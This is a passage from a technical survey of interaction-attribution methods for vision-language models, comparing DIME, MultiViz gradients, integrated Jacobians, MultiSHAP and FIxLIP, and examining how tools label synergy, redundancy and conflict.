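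This is good evidence that the split works when its averages come from a finite sample. It's also an easy case for LIME, because the total is exactly linear in the elements of one vector when the other is held constant. A model's output is unlikely to be this close to linear in the regions of a photograph.

For real models, where the correct contributions are unknown, Lyu and colleagues swapped the question paired with each image and measured the cosine distance between the old and new image heatmaps. This distance is 0 for heatmaps with the same pattern and about 1 for unrelated ones. They used 100 examples each from VQA and CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The additive heatmap barely changed, with distances of 0.001 for LXMERT on VQA and 0.005 for the MDETR model on CLEVR. The interaction heatmap changed much more, with distances of 0.808 and 0.295.

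The small distances follow almost automatically from the method, because the additive heatmap averages over N questions and swapping one of them has little effect whatever the model does. The large distances are also weak evidence, because heatmaps of pure noise would change even more. The test can reveal a programming error, but it can't show that the interaction heatmap marks the right regions.

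A third test compared the sizes of the weights. MDETR answers 99.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, and these questions are hard to answer without combining text and image. Over 100 examples, the five largest weights in the image's interaction heatmap averaged 1.63, more than four times the average in its additive heatmap. For the text, the interaction weights averaged 3.81, and the additive weights were about 60% as large. The text's additive part is plausible, since a question's wording alone often shows whether the answer should be a number, a colour, or yes or no.

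The heatmaps also revealed some errors behind correct answers. In 8 of 118 VQA examples, LXMERT's interaction heatmap marked the wrong object, which happened to have the right property. One question was about a dog's paws, but the heatmap marked a nearby cat that was also white. In a different example, LXMERT failed to give the answer "silver and red" for a two-coloured hydrant, and the heatmap showed that the hydrant's red tip lowered the interaction part of that answer's score. Lyu and colleagues infer that the model didn't recognise the tip as part of the hydrant. This may be right, but the heatmap doesn't show why the tip lowered the score.

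### The second-order gradient in MultiViz

MultiViz includes DIME, but Liang and colleagues also propose a faster method that starts from a word of the user's choice. Inside the model, the word is a list of numbers t₁, …, t_d, called its embedding. The method differentiates the output with respect to each of these numbers and adds up the results. It then differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel or region v_j of the image:

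m_j = ∂/∂v_j (∂f/∂t₁ + ∂f/∂t₂ + … + ∂f/∂t_d).

The first derivative measures how sensitive the output is to the word, and the second measures how this sensitivity changes with the image. If the model is additive, the sensitivity to the word doesn't depend on the image, so every m_j is zero. The visualization highlights the regions where m_j is largest in magnitude. In the paper's example, choosing the word "birds" highlights all the birds in a photograph.

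Each such map takes only two or three seconds on one graphics processor, but the method requires access to the model's internals and a differentiable path from input to output. LXMERT runs the image through an object detector first, so its output isn't differentiable with respect to the pixels, and the method scores the detector's boxes instead.

### Necessary and sufficient?

The method rests on Liang and colleagues' claim that second derivatives are a necessary and sufficient test, which Liang (2024), in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, repeats unchanged. In full, the condition is that an interaction exists exactly when

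E[(∂²f/∂t∂v)²] > 0,

where E is an average over inputs. For a smooth function, this is correct if the average covers every combination of text and image values in a range. If the average square is zero, the second derivative is zero throughout that range, and the function must be additive there.

The picture, however, uses the derivative at a single input. An appendix to the MultiViz paper describes this as an approximation that avoids computing the average. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) also uses a single input, and notes that earlier work did too, because the aim is to describe the model near that input. This is reasonable, but the theorem no longer applies in full. A non-zero value at one input still proves that a smooth model has an interaction, but a zero doesn't rule out an interaction elsewhere in the function.

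The distinction matters most when a model is confident. Suppose a smooth version of the first skunk classifier computes 4 · s(t) · s(v), where s is a logistic curve of slope 20, centred halfway, that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from harmless to insulting. The mixed difference between the insult and the harmless pair is 4.00, but the second derivative at the insult is about 0.000003. Both curves have flattened out there, so a tiny change in either input has almost no effect.

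Averaging second derivatives over the data can still miss an interaction. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network that computes XOR and is flat around all four possible inputs, so its second derivatives are zero at every example even though the output depends entirely on the interaction. The paper's method, Integrated Hessians, combines second derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual input. The path crosses the steep parts of the function, so the method correctly finds a negative interaction when both features are on.

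### Networks made of flat pieces

Any network built only from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, like ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its graph consists of flat pieces, where the second derivative is zero, joined at creases. A random input almost never falls exactly on a crease, so the average in the theorem is zero however strong the interactions are. Torop and colleagues point out that averaging the second derivatives at many nearby inputs also gives zero.

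The interaction is in the creases. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a generalised second derivative that is, in effect, an infinitely narrow spike at each crease and can be used inside an integral. This doesn't fix the formula above, because the formula squares the derivative. If we round off the crease in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and then make it steadily sharper, the average squared derivative grows without limit, whereas ignoring the crease gives zero.

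This makes one of Liang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. All the second derivatives were zero for a model that predicts outcomes from intensive-care records, so they concluded that its interactions were negligible and left them out of the display. If that network is piecewise linear, the derivatives would have been zero whether or not its inputs interacted. Computing a few mixed differences would have shown whether the interactions were negligible.

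One remedy is to smooth the network before differentiating. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth version equal to log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which is closer to ReLU for larger β. This requires no retraining, but the result depends on the β the user chooses. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at a point where the inputs sum to 1, the second derivative is 0.20 with β = 1 and 0.0005 with β = 10.

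Torop and colleagues object that rounding every unit inside a network smooths the output unevenly. They average the network's *output* over random noise around the input and take the second derivative of that average. This second derivative generally isn't zero, because the noise reaches across the creases, and they can estimate it from first derivatives alone. They tested both methods on a small ReLU network that had memorised a surface with a different second derivative in each of four quadrants: 5, 3, 12 and −10. Where the quadrants meet, their estimate stayed near the average of 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels. The SoftPlus estimate matched that average only over a narrow range of β. Recent work on image classifiers hasn't settled which smoothing to use. *H-Sets* (2026) uses an approximation of ReLU other than SoftPlus because it gave less noisy explanations.

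Many multimodal models avoid the problem because they multiply text and image information somewhere, such as in cross-modal attention or in the dot product of a dual encoder. For a dual encoder, the mixed second derivative is the dot product of the two encoders' first derivatives, which can be non-zero even if both encoders are piecewise linear.

### Adding up the embedding

Summing over the word's embedding causes a separate problem, which affects smooth models too. If raising v_j increases the model's sensitivity to t₁ by 3 and lowers its sensitivity to t₂ by 3, the two effects cancel and m_j is zero. The region then doesn't appear on the map, even though it interacts with the word.

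Summing the derivatives measures what happens when every number in the embedding rises by the same tiny amount. This direction has no special connection to the word "birds". Rotating the whole embedding space and adjusting the next layer to compensate would change the map but leave all the model's outputs the same, so the map depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Liang and colleagues took absolute values before the second differentiation in one of their tests, but this doesn't prevent cancellation. If the sensitivities to t₁ and t₂ are both positive, their absolute values still change by 3 and −3. A safer method would compute the second derivative for each component separately and then combine the magnitudes, but a straightforward implementation would need one backward pass per component, often several hundred. An option that needs less computation is to follow the direction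 from a reference embedding to the word's actual embedding. This direction at least has a meaning, because moving along it makes the word more fully present.

### Does the map find the right object?

Liang and colleagues tested the maps on 52 phrases from CLEVR, each referring to a single object whose position is known. They ranked the objects by the average magnitude of the second derivative inside each object's box.

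| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR | Correct object first | Correct object in top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDETR | 99.5% | 55.8% | 80.7% |
| CNN+LSTM+SA (an older model) | 68.5% | 21.2% | 32.7% |

They argue that MDETR is so accurate that it must link nearly all phrases to the right objects, so they take the 80.7% as evidence that the maps are faithful. By the same argument, the map's first choice was wrong for 23 of the 52 phrases. The older model's lower scores fit its lower accuracy, but the comparison covers only two models, so the maps may instead work better on one architecture than the other.

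The test also differentiated the sum of the logits of all possible answers rather than examining the model's answer directly. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this sum but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the sum can change without affecting the prediction. An interaction that raises the correct answer's logit and lowers another's by the same amount would cancel out in the sum.

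The results were weaker on Flickr-30k, a set of captioned photographs. Across 20 image-caption pairs, the maps matched 44% of the objects for ViLT and 35% for CLIP, compared with 34% for random matching. CLIP has to combine text and image to rank captions, so its near-chance result can't mean that it has no interactions. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's gradients were scattered across the image, which made it hard to pick out any one object.

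### Which word goes with which region

DIME's interaction heatmap doesn't show which word a region interacts with. In the cup and plate example, one model links each word to its own object, and a miswired model links each word to the other object. If each word and each object appears in half of the sampled captions and pictures, all four units have an additive weight of 1 and an interaction weight of 1 in both models. DIME therefore produces the same heatmaps for both.

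A second-order gradient can distinguish the two models. If each word and patch is represented by a single number, the map for "cup" gives the cup patch a value of 2 and the plate patch 0 in the first model, and the reverse in the miswired one. This map covers only the word "cup", so the user needs a second map for "plate". A user who checks only the words that seem important could miss an interaction with an unexpected word.

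The gradient map also does not show how much the interaction matters. It highlights the largest values in each image, so it can look just as striking when all the values are tiny. DIME's weights are in logits, so users can compare them with the additive weights and see whether the interaction had much influence on the answer.

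## Scoring each pair of word and image patch

Pairwise attribution scores every combination of a word and a patch, so one table is enough to tell the correctly wired cup and plate model from the miswired one. The difficulty is the table's size. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens produce 5,880 cells. The methods differ mainly in how they fill the table.

### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller and colleagues designed their method, which later comparisons call XCLIP, for dual encoders. It starts from the mixed difference for an image a and a caption b, using a black image r_a and padding tokens r_b as references.

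The difference between two outputs equals the integral of the derivative along a path between the two inputs. Using this rule once for the image and once for the caption turns the mixed difference into a double integral of the second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j, summed over the numbers x_i that describe the image and y_j that describe the caption.

For most models, computing this would take second derivatives at a whole grid of points. But a dual encoder's output is Σ_k g_k(x) h_k(y), where k runs over the dimensions of the two vectors it compares. The image encoder g never sees the caption, and the text encoder h never sees the image, so the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals. Along a straight line from the reference to the input, the image integral is (a − r_a)_i · J^a_ki, where

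J^a_ki = the average of ∂g_k/∂x_i at N evenly spaced points between r_a and a.

A table of first derivatives like this is a Jacobian, hence the method's name. The text side works the same way, and the score for image number i and text number j is

A_ij = (a − r_a)_i · (Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj) · (b − r_b)_j.

Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps, so the split needs 50 points per encoder instead of a grid of 2,500. The split doesn't work for fusion models, where the derivative for a patch depends on the caption.

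Integrated Jacobians also avoid two weaknesses of the MultiViz gradient. Because they average along the path, they give the insult the full 4.00 instead of almost zero for the smooth skunk classifier, a dual encoder with one-dimensional vectors. They also multiply each derivative by how far the corresponding number in the embedding has moved from the reference, so the sum over a word's embedding no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

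A is large because each patch and each token is a long vector. In a common version of CLIP, with 768 numbers per patch and 512 per token, 196 patches and 30 tokens produce 2.3 billion entries. Moeller and colleagues add up the entries for each pair of patch and token to get one score per pair.

Summing over the image side first gives each patch a vector u, its share of the change from the black image's vector to the real image's vector. Each token gets a vector w in the same way, and the score for a patch and a token is the dot product u · w.

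A user can select a phrase and add up its tokens' scores for each patch to get a heatmap over the image. Selecting a box in the image gives a heatmap over the caption instead. Both heatmaps come from the same table of scores, so they are consistent. The method can also compare two captions or two photographs by using the same encoder for both.

Moeller and colleagues usually attribute the score to the vectors in each encoder's second-to-last layer, because attributing it to the pixels and words themselves would take a lot of computation. By that layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. A high score for the top left patch therefore means that the network stores something relevant there, but the relevant pixels could be elsewhere in the image.

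### Do the reference inputs score zero?

The scores always add up to the mixed difference, apart from numerical error. Moeller and colleagues treat them as a breakdown of the similarity itself, which is valid only if f(r_a, b), f(a, r_b) and f(r_a, r_b) are all close to zero. They assume this because the references are uninformative, but they report no measurements to confirm it.

An uninformative input can have a score well above zero. CLIP is trained only to score matching pairs above mismatched ones, so adding a constant to every similarity would not affect training. Suppose a matching pair scores 0.30 and all three reference pairs score 0.20. The mixed difference is then 0.10, and the map accounts for only a third of the similarity. This does little harm if the missing part is constant, because a constant doesn't change which caption scores highest. But if the photograph instead scores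 0.25 with the padding tokens, the mixed difference falls to 0.05, and no cell in the map shows the photograph's tendency to score highly with any text.

Baniecki and colleagues found that the score of an empty image with an empty caption stays about the same for captions of different lengths. This is indirect evidence that the score is constant, but not that it is zero, and they used different stand-ins for missing inputs. They also found that a partly masked pair can score lower than an empty one. Since CLIP rarely gives an image and a caption a negative similarity, the empty pair probably scores above zero. For any particular image and caption, three extra runs of the model would settle the question.

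### What the scores reveal about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues used photographs from Coco, a captioned data set with boxes drawn around the objects. They selected photographs that show at least two kinds of object, each appearing once. The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between a word and another object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on Coco. A mismatched pair therefore often lowers the overall score CLIP gives the caption, at least relative to a black image and padding.

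They also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a hand-made set of about 100 Coco examples, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the replaced word and the object's box. On template-generated captions from another data set, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases, but the score for the pair fell in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of these cases, the map didn't show the fall in the expected place. The text encoder mixes information between words, so part of the effect may have moved to other words in the caption.

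Two CLIP models with the same architecture can differ widely in how well they link words to objects. For OpenAI's original model, a median of 72.3% of the positive scores on Coco fell inside the object's bounding box. For a model trained on the public LAION data set, the median was 49.4%. Five epochs of ordinary caption matching on Coco raised these figures to 78.0% and 71.1%. This training used no boxes, so much of the LAION model's weakness probably came from unfamiliarity with this kind of picture and caption.

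Differences between objects are harder to interpret. In the LAION model, the average share inside the box was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards, but sheep often fill much of a photograph, while snowboards are thin and small. Even a random map puts more of its colour inside a larger box, and Moeller and colleagues excluded only objects no larger than one patch, so the ranking partly reflects size. The comparison before and after training avoids this problem because it uses the same boxes.

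Moeller and colleagues then examined the worst cases, about 200 for each of three models, in which less than 20% of the positive scores fell inside the box. About half were scenes whose objects usually occur together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. The rest involved scores spilling over the edge of the box, partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, and objects the model had confused with something else. They conclude that CLIP has trouble distinguishing objects that commonly appear together, and suggest adding training examples that separate them.

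This is plausible, since a model that only has to pick the right caption gains little from separating a bat from the player holding it. The map may be correct in these cases. If the model recognises "baseball bat" partly by the field, a map that colours the field explains the model faithfully, even though it doesn't locate the bat.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), a psycholinguistics study, uses the same scores to predict where people look in a scene while they process a sentence.

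### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The obvious way to score a pair without gradients is to mask units and record the output. Let Δ_ij(S) be the mixed difference for a word i and a patch j while a set S of the other units stays visible. With n units in total, there are 2ⁿ⁻² possible sets S, and an interaction index is a weighted average of Δ_ij(S) over all of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) gives a general formula that covers the common versions of the index.

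The Shapley interaction index gives every size of S the same total weight, from no other units visible to all of them. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set S the same weight, which is equivalent to making each other unit visible independently with probability 1/2. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) defines the weighted Banzhaf index by replacing 1/2 with a probability p that the user chooses.

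Coin flips rarely leave nearly all units visible or nearly all masked. With 57 other units, about 97% of the sets contain between 21 and 36 of them. The Banzhaf index therefore describes how the model behaves when about half of the input is missing, while the Shapley index also gives substantial weight to nearly complete and nearly empty inputs.

The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf indices matters most when many units interact at once. Suppose a model adds 10 points only when one word and all five patches of an object are visible. The Shapley index gives each pair in this group 10/5 = 2 points. The Banzhaf index gives each pair 10/16, or about 0.6, because only one of the 16 possible combinations of the other four units has all four visible.

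If the caption and the picture in the first skunk classifier are treated as one unit each, there are no other units to average over, and both indices give the insult an interaction of 4. Some definitions halve this to 2, which matches the even split in Shapley values. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove this relation in general in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*.

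Halving the interaction score makes sense in a square matrix with a row and a column for every unit, because each pair appears twice. An interaction of 4 is then split into two cells of 2. A table of words by patches has only one cell per pair, so after halving, the table shows only half of the interaction. The map looks the same either way, but the halved scores are no longer comparable with the units' own effects or with another tool's scores.

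### MultiSHAP

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies this idea to fusion models as well as dual encoders. It chooses a random set of patches and words to keep visible, then replaces the other patches with zeros and the other words with mask tokens. For every pair of a hidden patch and a hidden word, it computes the mixed difference from adding them back. It repeats this for up to 128 sets and averages the results for each pair. A given patch and word are both hidden in about a quarter of the sets, so with 128 sets each score averages about 32 mixed differences.

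Wang and Wang present the result as the Shapley interaction index, but their published algorithm draws all sets with equal probability, so it estimates the Banzhaf index. Their text mentions stratifying the draws by size, which the algorithm doesn't do. Drawing every size equally often wouldn't be enough to fix this, because a patch and a word are more often both missing from a small set than from a large one, so a plain average would give small sets too much weight. The paper is also inconsistent about halving, so for the insult its formula gives 2 and its algorithm gives 4.

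Wang and Wang describe the method as suitable for closed models because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It does need a numerical score for each masked input, so a service that returns only a written answer isn't enough. For question answering, the paper describes the score as the logit of the predicted answer, but then defines the symbol as the correct answer. These differ only when the model is wrong. In that case, using the predicted answer explains why the model gave it, while using the correct answer explains how the model scored the answer it should have given.

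Wang and Wang summarise each map with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of all absolute scores. They interpret values above 0.5 as a sign that the model relies mainly on evidence that works together. The ratio ranges from 0.41 to 0.62 in their ten examples, and its averages for four data sets lie between 0.515 and 0.558. A map of random noise would score about 0.5, because positive and negative errors are equally common. With hundreds of cells per example and about 32 mixed differences per cell, sampling error could push the ratio towards 0.5 regardless of what the model does. Running the method twice on the same example and comparing the maps cell by cell would show how much of each map is noise.

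There are also errors in the table of examples. The positive and negative parts should add up to the total, but in three of the ten rows they don't:

| Example | Positive | Negative | Their sum | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (rare disease) | 23.36 | 27.41 | 50.77 | 67.78 |
| 6 (question answering) | 22.21 | 30.87 | 53.08 | 67.65 |
| 10 (caption matching) | 32.93 | 34.06 | 66.99 | 66.09 |

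In the first two rows, the printed ratios roughly match the parts, so the totals are probably wrong. The caption-matching totals, which range from 64 to 96, are also odd because they would mean an average of about 0.2 per cell, while CLIP's similarity for a whole image and caption is seldom far above 0.3. Wang and Wang probably multiplied the similarity by CLIP's internal scale factor of about 100 instead of using the plain cosine they describe.

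In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the model is shown a photograph of a brown dog and a white dog, asked "Are both dogs white?", and correctly answers "no". The brown dog's patches have strong positive scores, while the white dog's patches have negative scores, including with the word "white". The positive scores add up to 32.74 and the negative ones to 46.64 in absolute value, so the positive scores make up a 0.41 share of the total. Wang and Wang interpret the negative scores as a filter that reduces the influence of misleading evidence.

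A simpler interpretation is that the misleading evidence still affects the answer. The explained output is the logit for "no", so a negative score means that the word "white" and the white dog together lower that logit by more than their separate effects would. A model that compares the dogs with the question should produce this effect. The model answered correctly because other evidence outweighed these pairs, and the map contains no sign of a separate filtering step.

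Wang and Wang also compared patients with three genetic syndromes. The average ratio was 0.61 for the syndrome with the most distinctive facial features, 0.59 for one with more variable features, and 0.54 for the least distinctive. Wang and Wang suggest that interactions between image and text contribute more when the face is more informative. But the ratio measures only the balance between positive and negative scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave it unchanged, so it can't show how much interactions contribute. Three groups would also fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

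### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues estimate all the scores together, using a method they call FIxLIP. It runs the model on many randomly masked versions of the image and caption, and then fits a simpler model to the outputs:

fitted output = e₀ + the sum of e_i over visible units + the sum of e_ij over visible pairs.

Here e_i is unit i's own effect and e_ij is the score of the pair i and j. A pair can be two words, two patches, or a word and a patch. For the two skunk classifiers, with the caption and the picture as units, the fit recovers the separate effects and the mixed difference exactly.

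Including the separate effects is important because otherwise the pair term has to account for them. An older method, InteractionLIME, fits only a constant and the cross-modal pairs. If all four combinations count equally, it gives the crude classifier a pair score of 2.67, although that classifier is additive. Moeller and colleagues also reimplemented InteractionLIME with 1,000 masked samples and found it very sensitive to its settings. With about 10 words and 200 patches, the fit has about 2,000 weights, twice the number of samples.

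In FIxLIP, each unit is visible with probability p. Baniecki and colleagues mainly use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and show that the fitted pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions. A higher p keeps the masked inputs closer to ordinary photographs and captions. The setting makes no difference to the pair scores if the model contains nothing more complex than pairs. But suppose it adds 6 points only when "smell", "wonderful" and the skunk patch are all visible. A fit that stops at pairs can't represent this exactly, and p determines where the errors go:

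| p | Score of each pair | Own effect of each unit | Fitted output, all visible (true value 6) | Fitted output, none visible (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.54 | 3.94 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.50 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | −2.94 | 5.84 | 2.06 |

With p = 0.7, the fit is best for the complete input, which is usually the one that needs explaining. But the scores depend heavily on p, so maps made with different values of p aren't comparable. The separate effects are all negative, although making a unit visible never lowers this model's output. They only compensate for pair scores that are too high when fewer units are visible. Three-way interactions like this may occur in practice. Baniecki and colleagues suspect one in a photograph, between the word "town" and two patches that each show part of the same word on a sign.

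### Many outputs from few encodings

FIxLIP draws the image masks and text masks independently, which saves a lot of computation with a dual encoder. The model can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions once each, then compare every image with every caption. These 2,000 encodings give a million outputs, each of which takes only a dot product to compute. This saving is the main practical reason for using Banzhaf weights. Nobody knows whether Shapley weights also allow independent image and text masks.

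Each masked image appears in 1,000 of the million outputs, so the outputs aren't independent. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on the noise in the resulting estimate of the fitting error. In this example, the estimate is at best as precise as one from a million independent samples and at worst as precise as one from 500.

On the SigLIP-2 model, crossing the masks made the model runs over 20 times faster. The whole procedure became only about five times faster, because drawing the masks and fitting the regression still take time. In the experiments, FIxLIP used about 2.1 million outputs per explanation with Banzhaf weights, but only about 131,000 with Shapley weights in a similar amount of time.

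The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the input. An input with 196 patches and 30 tokens has 226 units and 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of those pairs are cross-modal, and most of the others join two patches. One shortcut is to fit only the cross-modal pairs. In principle this doesn't bias the cross-modal scores, because the masks are independent, but the omitted interactions alter the units' own effects and add noise.

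The other shortcut is riskier. It keeps only the units with the largest first-order scores. Keeping 72 units, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs. A word that adds 2 points with one patch and subtracts 2 with another can have a first-order score of zero, so this filter would drop it despite its two strong interactions.

Baniecki and colleagues draw the strongest pairs as red or blue lines between words and patches, or let the user choose one word or patch and colour the others by their scores with it. In one of their pictures, the strongest line joins the text token "doll" to a patch of the image showing the word "dollar".

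If each modality has its own colour scale, the highest-scoring word and the highest-scoring patch both appear in full colour, even when one has a much higher score than the other. Baniecki and colleagues therefore prefer a shared scale for comparing words with patches.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a dual encoder for biomedical images and text.

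### Access and computation

| | Integrated Jacobians | MultiSHAP | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable models | Differentiable dual encoders | Any model that returns a score | Designed for dual encoders |
| Access needed | Internal vectors and gradients | Masked inputs and scores | Masked inputs and scores |
| Stand-in for the image | Black image | Zeros | Zeros after normalisation (average colour) |
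| Stand-in for the text | Padding tokens | Mask tokens | Hiding tokens from attention |
| Other units while scoring a pair | All move together from reference to input | Each visible with probability ½ | Each visible with probability p |
| Pairs within a caption or image | No | No | Yes |
| Main cost | 50 Jacobians per encoder | Model runs grow with words × patches | Regression grows with the number of pairs |

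The three methods can give different scores for the same pair even with perfect estimates, because they use different stand-ins and treat the other units differently. Only integrated Jacobians have no sampling error, so running them twice gives the same map. More steps make the numerical integration more accurate but don't affect the choice of reference.

Computing integrated Jacobians can take too much memory. Baniecki and colleagues couldn't run the published code on the version of CLIP with 196 patches when captions had more than 24 tokens. This limit probably comes from the code rather than the method, because storing one vector per patch and one per token, and multiplying them only at the end, would take far less memory than storing the full table of billions of entries.

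MultiSHAP took 17.5 seconds per example with 32 random sets and 70 seconds with 128, using the ViLT fusion model on a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip. With 128 sets, 500 examples took 9.7 hours. Each image had 49 patches. An image with 196 patches has four times as many pairs for the same caption, and each pair needs its own model runs.

A more efficient estimator would be especially useful for fusion models, because crossing the masks saves little computation when the model processes both modalities together. Thies and colleagues propose ProxySHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the masked outputs and computes the trees' interactions exactly, without further runs of the original model. They show an explanation of SigLIP-2 that needed only 2,048 model calls. FIxLIP can get its two million outputs from about 2,900 encodings if it splits them evenly between images and captions,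 so the saving for SigLIP-2 is far less than thousandfold. A fusion model would need two million runs to produce that many outputs, so the saving there would be about a thousandfold.

The drawback is that the map describes the trees rather than the original model. If no path in any tree tests both a word and a patch, the pair scores exactly zero, whatever the original model does. Thies and colleagues propose a correction for the difference between the trees and the model, but it becomes noisy with many units. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, and even a small image has more patches than that.

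### Generative vision-language models

Generative models are harder to explain because each answer token could have its own table of words and patches. The model outputs a new set of logits at each step, as *DEX-AR* (2026) describes, and the earlier answer tokens are inputs too.

The masking methods apply here if the user fixes the answer and explains its log-probability, but integrated Jacobians don't, since the output isn't a dot product of embeddings from two separate encoders. However, masking requires a separate run through the language model for each combination of a masked image and a masked prompt, so crossing the masks saves only vision encoder computation. Wang and Wang mention LLaVA, a generative model, in their introduction but tested MultiSHAP only on two question-answering models and CLIP.

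*Tracing the Evidence* follows information between tokens inside a generative model. Each token adds a vector to the representations of later tokens. The method subtracts the average contribution of the token's modality from this vector and measures how well the remainder aligns with the later token's total update. It keeps only positive values, then combines direct routes with all indirect routes through other tokens.

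The result is a table of token pairs, but its entries aren't cross-modal interactions in the sense of a mixed difference. The crude skunk classifier would still be additive if it were built inside a language model. If the skunk patch passed its 2 points through the position of the word "smell", the table would show a strong link between the patch and the word, even though the mixed difference would be zero. The table also can't show that a patch counts against an answer, because it has no negative entries. Since tokens only influence later ones, a model that places the image first can have entries from patches to words but none from words to patches.

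## Synergy, redundancy and conflict

A negative score between a word and a patch can mean that the two repeat each other or that one cancels the other. Researchers name these cases inconsistently.

### What the sign does and doesn't show

Suppose three models score how positive a speaker's mood is from the speaker's words and face. For one clip, they give these outputs:

| Model | Neither | Words only | Face only | Both | Mixed difference |
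|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Suppression | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Additive conflict | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundancy model, either the cheerful words or the smile is enough for the full score. In the suppression model, the face has no effect by itself but cancels the effect of the words, as a blank stare might when someone says "how wonderful". In the additive conflict model, the words add 2 and a frown subtracts 2, each regardless of the other, so they have opposite effects but don't interact.

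The sign shows only whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A positive sign is ambiguous too, because redundancy can produce it. If the words and the face are each enough to lower the score to −3, the outputs are 0, −3, −3 and −3, and the mixed difference is +3. In a two-class model whose logits are opposites, the same redundancy therefore looks negative on one class's map and positive on the other's. A user needs all four outputs to tell the cases apart.

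### M2Lens sorts by Shapley values

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *M2Lens*, present an interactive tool for sentiment models that use language, voice and facial expressions. It sorts predictions into dominance, complement and conflict. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, gives each feature a score, and the tool adds up the scores within each modality. This gives three numbers per prediction. The printed rule then works in this order:

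1. If any of the three numbers is too close to zero, the label is "others".
2. Otherwise, the label is "dominance" if one number has the same sign as the total and is at least a set fraction of ‖I‖, the overall size of the three.
3. Otherwise, the label is "conflict" if two numbers have opposite signs and the total divided by ‖I‖ is at or below a threshold.
4. Otherwise, the label is "complement" if two numbers share a sign.

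An additive model can produce all three labels, because each modality's Shapley value is its own contribution relative to the reference. For example, if ‖I‖ is the sum of the absolute values and the thresholds are 0.3 for step 1, 0.6 for dominance and 0.2 for conflict, contributions of (4, 0.5, 0.5) count as dominance, (2, 2, 2) as complement, and (2, −1, −1) as conflict.

The rule also gives odd results. A prediction that depends on language alone counts as "others" rather than dominance, because step 1 requires all three modalities to matter. At least two of any three non-zero numbers share a sign, so "complement" includes every case left after step 3. With the thresholds above, 3, 2 and −1 count as complement, but −3, −2 and 1 count as conflict because their total is negative. The printed formula is probably missing an absolute value.

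The tool chooses thresholds that put the average influences of the types as far apart as possible, so the same three numbers could get different labels in two models.

### The same outputs under different names

Wang and Wang call every negative pair score in MultiSHAP "suppressive". They define such a score as a sign of conflict or redundancy, but mention only conflicting evidence in the caption of their main examples. In one example, the model misdiagnosed a patient with a genetic syndrome, and the scores around the eyes and mouth were mostly negative. Wang and Wang conclude that the model wrongly down-weighted important evidence. The scores would also be negative if those patches repeated evidence already in the text.

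*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compares the joint output with the output for each modality alone. It defines synergy as a joint output that differs from both single outputs, redundancy as all three outputs being equal, and uniqueness as a joint output that equals only one of the single outputs. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) proposes similar definitions for human annotators. Neither set of definitions uses the output with both inputs missing, so they can't distinguish an interaction from a sum of the modalities' separate effects.

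| Outputs (neither, words, face, both) | Mixed difference | MultiSHAP | M2Lens | I2MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | Synergistic | Complement | Synergy |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0 | No interaction | Complement | Synergy |
| 0, 3, 3, 3 | −3 | Suppressive | Complement | Redundancy |
| 0, 2, 0, 0 | −2 | Suppressive | Conflict | Unique to the face |
| 0, 2, −2, 0 | 0 | No interaction | Conflict | Synergy |

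The M2Lens column uses only the signs of the two Shapley values, because the full rule needs three modalities. The additive conflict in the last row has a different name in each tool.

### Partial information decomposition

Synergy and redundancy have another meaning in information theory. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with two letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, the information is synergistic because the letters are informative only together. If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant.

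Partial information decomposition (PID) measures these amounts in bits. It starts from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. For two modalities X₁ and X₂ and an answer Y, PID divides the information into redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

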